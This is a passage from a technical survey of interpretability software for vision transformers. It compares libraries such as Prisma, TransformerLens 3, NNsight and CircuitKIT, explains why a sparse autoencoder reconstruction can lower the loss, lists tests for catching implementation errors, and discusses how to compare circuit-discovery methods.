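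Memory becomes a serious problem when storing activations for many images. Saving the residual stream after each of the 12 blocks takes 460,800 numbers per image, or 1.8 MB at four bytes each. Saving what each head writes to the residual stream takes 12 times as much, about 22 GB for 1,000 photographs. Researchers therefore usually store only some of the activations.

### Prisma

*Prisma* (2025) describes the library that Joseph and Nanda introduced in their 2024 post. The library adapts TransformerLens, which Nanda created for language models. The first version supported plain vision transformers and CLIP. By 2025, Prisma covered more than 75 image and video models, and its developers had released more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders and related models. A shared class, HookedViT, gives researchers access to each layer's activations, so they can move an experiment from CLIP to DINO with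 few changes. Prisma also links to ACDC for circuit discovery. Huang and Chang used Prisma for their counting network, and Żukowska and colleagues used it for their comparison with EAP.

In November 2025, Prisma had 372 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained networks. These are uploaded sets of weights, including autoencoders, so the number isn't comparable with the 75 models that Prisma supports. The uploads include ImageNet transformers in several sizes, with and without MLPs. The versions without MLPs are useful for circuit research because only attention heads write to their residual stream.

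### Why a reconstruction can lower the loss

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring the network's loss. A reconstruction leaves out some information, so the loss should normally rise, but in some tests in *Prisma* it fell. The largest drops were small, from 6.7622 to 6.7578 for CLIP and from 1.8854 to 1.8694 for DINO.

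One possible explanation is that the autoencoder removes noise. If part of an activation misleads the later layers and the learned features cannot express that part, the reconstruction helps the network. Another is that the reconstruction only makes the network less confident. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 1.39. If those probabilities become 0.9 and 0.01, the loss falls to 1.01, although the classifier makes the same mistakes.

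The CLIP figures are hard to interpret for another reason. A network that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of ln 1000, or 6.908, and CLIP's loss is only slightly lower. This suggests that the logits were similarities that hadn't been divided by CLIP's temperature. If so, the loss mostly measures how far the correct class's similarity exceeds the average. The drop of 0.0044 would then correspond to about 0.44 in CLIP's usual logits, at a temperature of 0.01. That change is not trivial, but it doesn't show whether the correct class gained on the classes with the most similar scores.

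An exact copy of the activation would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss doesn't make the reconstruction a better description of the network. Researchers who want to explain the original network should also report accuracy and the KL divergence from its predictions.

### General tools on images

TransformerLens's developers originally had to reimplement each kind of model in a common format. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and uses an adapter to give its parts standard names. It launched with support for 48 architectures, including LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP. The developers have since verified a few plain vision transformers, though they still call it a library for "Generative Language Models". According to TransformerLens's *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove the older model class, HookedTransformer, so long-running projects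 will have to convert their code.

NNsight and Captum are less tied to one kind of model. With NNsight, a researcher attaches a block of ordinary code to a model run to read or change activations. Captum provides general gradient-based attribution methods for PyTorch models, including integrated gradients. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes both as having only partial or experimental support for circuit discovery. A researcher can program a circuit search in NNsight, but must supply the image pairs, the effect metric and the tests.

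OSU NLP Group's *saev* trains sparse autoencoders on vision transformers and includes a web viewer for the learned features. It is based on Joseph Bloom's autoencoder code. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, counted 497 commits (recorded code changes) by six people. One person made about 64% of them, judging by the site's measure of how evenly the six shared the work, so the project depends heavily on that person.

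InterpKit is meant to work on any Hugging Face model, including vision models, without the user labelling the model's parts. This is convenient for ablating a whole layer, but a patching experiment on image positions still requires the researcher to know what each token represents.

| Tool | Image models | Main operations | Circuit search | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | More than 75 image and video models | Storing and replacing activations, sparse autoencoders | Link to ACDC | Joseph and collaborators |
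| TransformerLens 3 | LLaVA and some plain vision transformers | Storing and replacing activations | None built in | Meyer and Larson |
| NNsight | PyTorch models in general | Reading and changing activations | Experimental | NDIF |
| Captum | PyTorch models in general | Gradient attribution | Partial | Meta |
| saev | Vision transformers | Training and viewing autoencoder features | Not its purpose | OSU NLP Group |
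| InterpKit | Hugging Face models in general | Ablation, probes, activation storage | Automated search | Independent |
| CircuitKIT | None listed | Patching, ablation, pruning, editing | 13 algorithms | Lexsi Labs |

Prisma is the natural starting point for studying a vision transformer it supports, especially if one of its trained autoencoders fits the research question. NNsight suits unusual architectures and CNNs, where researchers would otherwise have to write the hooks themselves.

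### Does CircuitKIT accept image models?

CircuitKIT, a library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, combines circuit discovery, evaluation and editing. Its first stable version loads models through the TransformerLens 2 series. Its 16 built-in tasks all use text, and its description mentions no image models. Planned support for TransformerLens 3 might let it load some vision transformers, but its data preparation tools would still need replacing because they fill text templates from a table and create corrupted inputs by swapping names, words or grammatical roles.

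Some of the automatic checks would also be less informative on images. CircuitKIT can check before a search that the clean and corrupted texts have the same number of tokens, because the gradient methods subtract activations position by position. A ViT-B/32 always has 50 tokens, so any two photographs would pass, even if the dog is on the left in one and the cat is on the right in the other. Other checks would still work well, such as whether the model usually answers correctly and whether the logit difference is large enough to study.

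Two of CircuitKIT's stable algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, need no corrupted input, which would be an advantage with images. IBCircuit learns which components to keep by balancing task performance against the amount of information that passes through. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the network. Seth and colleagues limited their comparison of six algorithms to GPT-2 small because IBCircuit needs a lot of memory on larger models. A ViT-B is smaller than GPT-2 small, so its size should not be an obstacle.

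### Testing an implementation

An error in the software can produce a plausible map, so it is worth running a few tests before any experiment.

Preprocessing is the easiest thing to get wrong. Pixel values need to be shifted and scaled as they were when the network was trained. With the usual ImageNet constants, a fully bright red value becomes 2.25. Many vision transformers instead use a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which gives 1. With the wrong constants, the network often still works, but less accurately. Users can test for this error by comparing the processed pixels with those from the original code, then checking that the network reaches its published accuracy on labelled photographs. Resizing and cropping need the same comparison, because a different crop shifts the image's contents relative to the patch grid.

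Errors in position numbers shift the whole map. Counting rows and columns from zero, the image patch at row r and column c of a ViT-B/32 has position

position = 1 + 7r + c

where the 1 accounts for the CLS token. Leaving it out moves every value by one square and wraps the end of each row onto the next. If a network has four registers after the CLS token, the 1 becomes 5, but some implementations put the registers last. The test is to blacken one image patch and compare the tokens before the first attention layer. For row 3 and column 5, only position 27 should change.

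A library can mislabel parts of the attention heads when it loads fused weights. Many implementations store the query, key and value weights in one matrix, which has 2,304 output columns in a ViT-B (3 types × 12 heads × 64 entries). Some list all the queries first, then all the keys and all the values. Others group the columns by head, listing the query, key and value of head 1, then those of head 2. If the library reads the columns in the first order but the network stores them in the second, it labels head 1's key as head 2's query. The code still runs because the shapes match, and head 1's query is correct in either order, so the researcher should compare every head's attention maps with those of the original network. The separate head outputs, plus the layer's constant term, should also add up to the attention layer's output.

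Altered normalisation is harder to notice because the predictions can stay the same. Some libraries simplify the analysis by moving the learned scale and shift of a normalisation layer into the next layer's weights. Suppose a normalised entry is 4, the learned scale is 0.5, the shift is 1 and the next weight is 3. The original network computes 3 · (0.5 · 4 + 1) = 9. The altered one computes 1.5 · 4 + 3 = 9, but its stored activation is 4 instead of 3, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the original activations would receive the wrong input. Comparing logits cannot reveal this, so the test has to compare stored activations at the layer where the autoencoder or probe will be used.

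The final check compares the complete outputs of the library's model with those of the original. The logits should match to within rounding error on a varied set of photographs. Matching only the top class is not enough, because patching often measures changes that don't alter it. If the logits don't match, comparing the residual streams block by block shows where the difference begins. Wrapping the original model, as TransformerLens 3 does, removes one source of such differences, but an adapter can still give an activation the wrong name.

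An intervention may do nothing even when the outputs match. Fast attention code sometimes doesn't create the attention weights as a separate object, so a hook may change a copy that the network does not use. The resulting scores of zero can make a head seem unimportant. Two tests catch most of these problems. Replacing an activation with its own value should leave the logits unchanged, and replacing it with very large random numbers should change them.

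### Comparing circuit methods

Shared software makes some comparisons much easier. Researchers can use the same weights, activation names and autoencoder features, so differences between their results are less likely to come from a private reimplementation, such as Kim's version of Rajaram's method.

In CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues made a fuller comparison for language models. They ran six algorithms on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small and compared the circuits with 15 attention heads known from earlier work. EAP-IG found nine of those heads. Its circuit scored 1.00 when everything outside it received corrupted activations, but only 0.70 when everything outside it was set to zero. CD-T found none of the 15 heads, because most of its top components were MLPs, but its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same tests. Using only one of these measures would have given a misleading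 ranking.

ACDC scored 0.21 and 0.04 and took 3,322 seconds, while EAP-IG took 87. Vi-CD, an adaptation of ACDC, did better than EAP-IG in vision transformers, but on a different test. CircuitKIT converted ACDC's connections into a fixed number of whole components, which Seth and colleagues consider a limitation of their procedure rather than of the search. Żukowska and colleagues counted connections and measured accuracy on one class. Neither result shows which search would do better on the other test.

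The vision studies by Żukowska, Kim, Anani and their colleagues also differ in their reference values and scores, so readers cannot rank their percentages against each other, even when the networks have the same architecture.

Two benchmarks in language research, MIB and InterpBench, score circuit methods on fixed sets of tasks. To compare Vi-CD with Kim's feature circuits in the same way, researchers would need to use the same weights, image pairs and effect metric for both. They would also need to run each circuit with several reference values and on images of other classes. Circuit size is harder to standardise, because a learned feature and a connection between two heads are not equivalent units.

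It is even harder to provide a known circuit to check results against. Rajaram and colleagues used Olah's car circuit in InceptionV1, but it has only four units and comes from a CNN. One could instead build a small vision transformer whose circuit is known by design, as InterpBench does with other transformers. This would test whether a search method finds the right components, though a method that succeeds there might still fail on a classifier trained on photographs.
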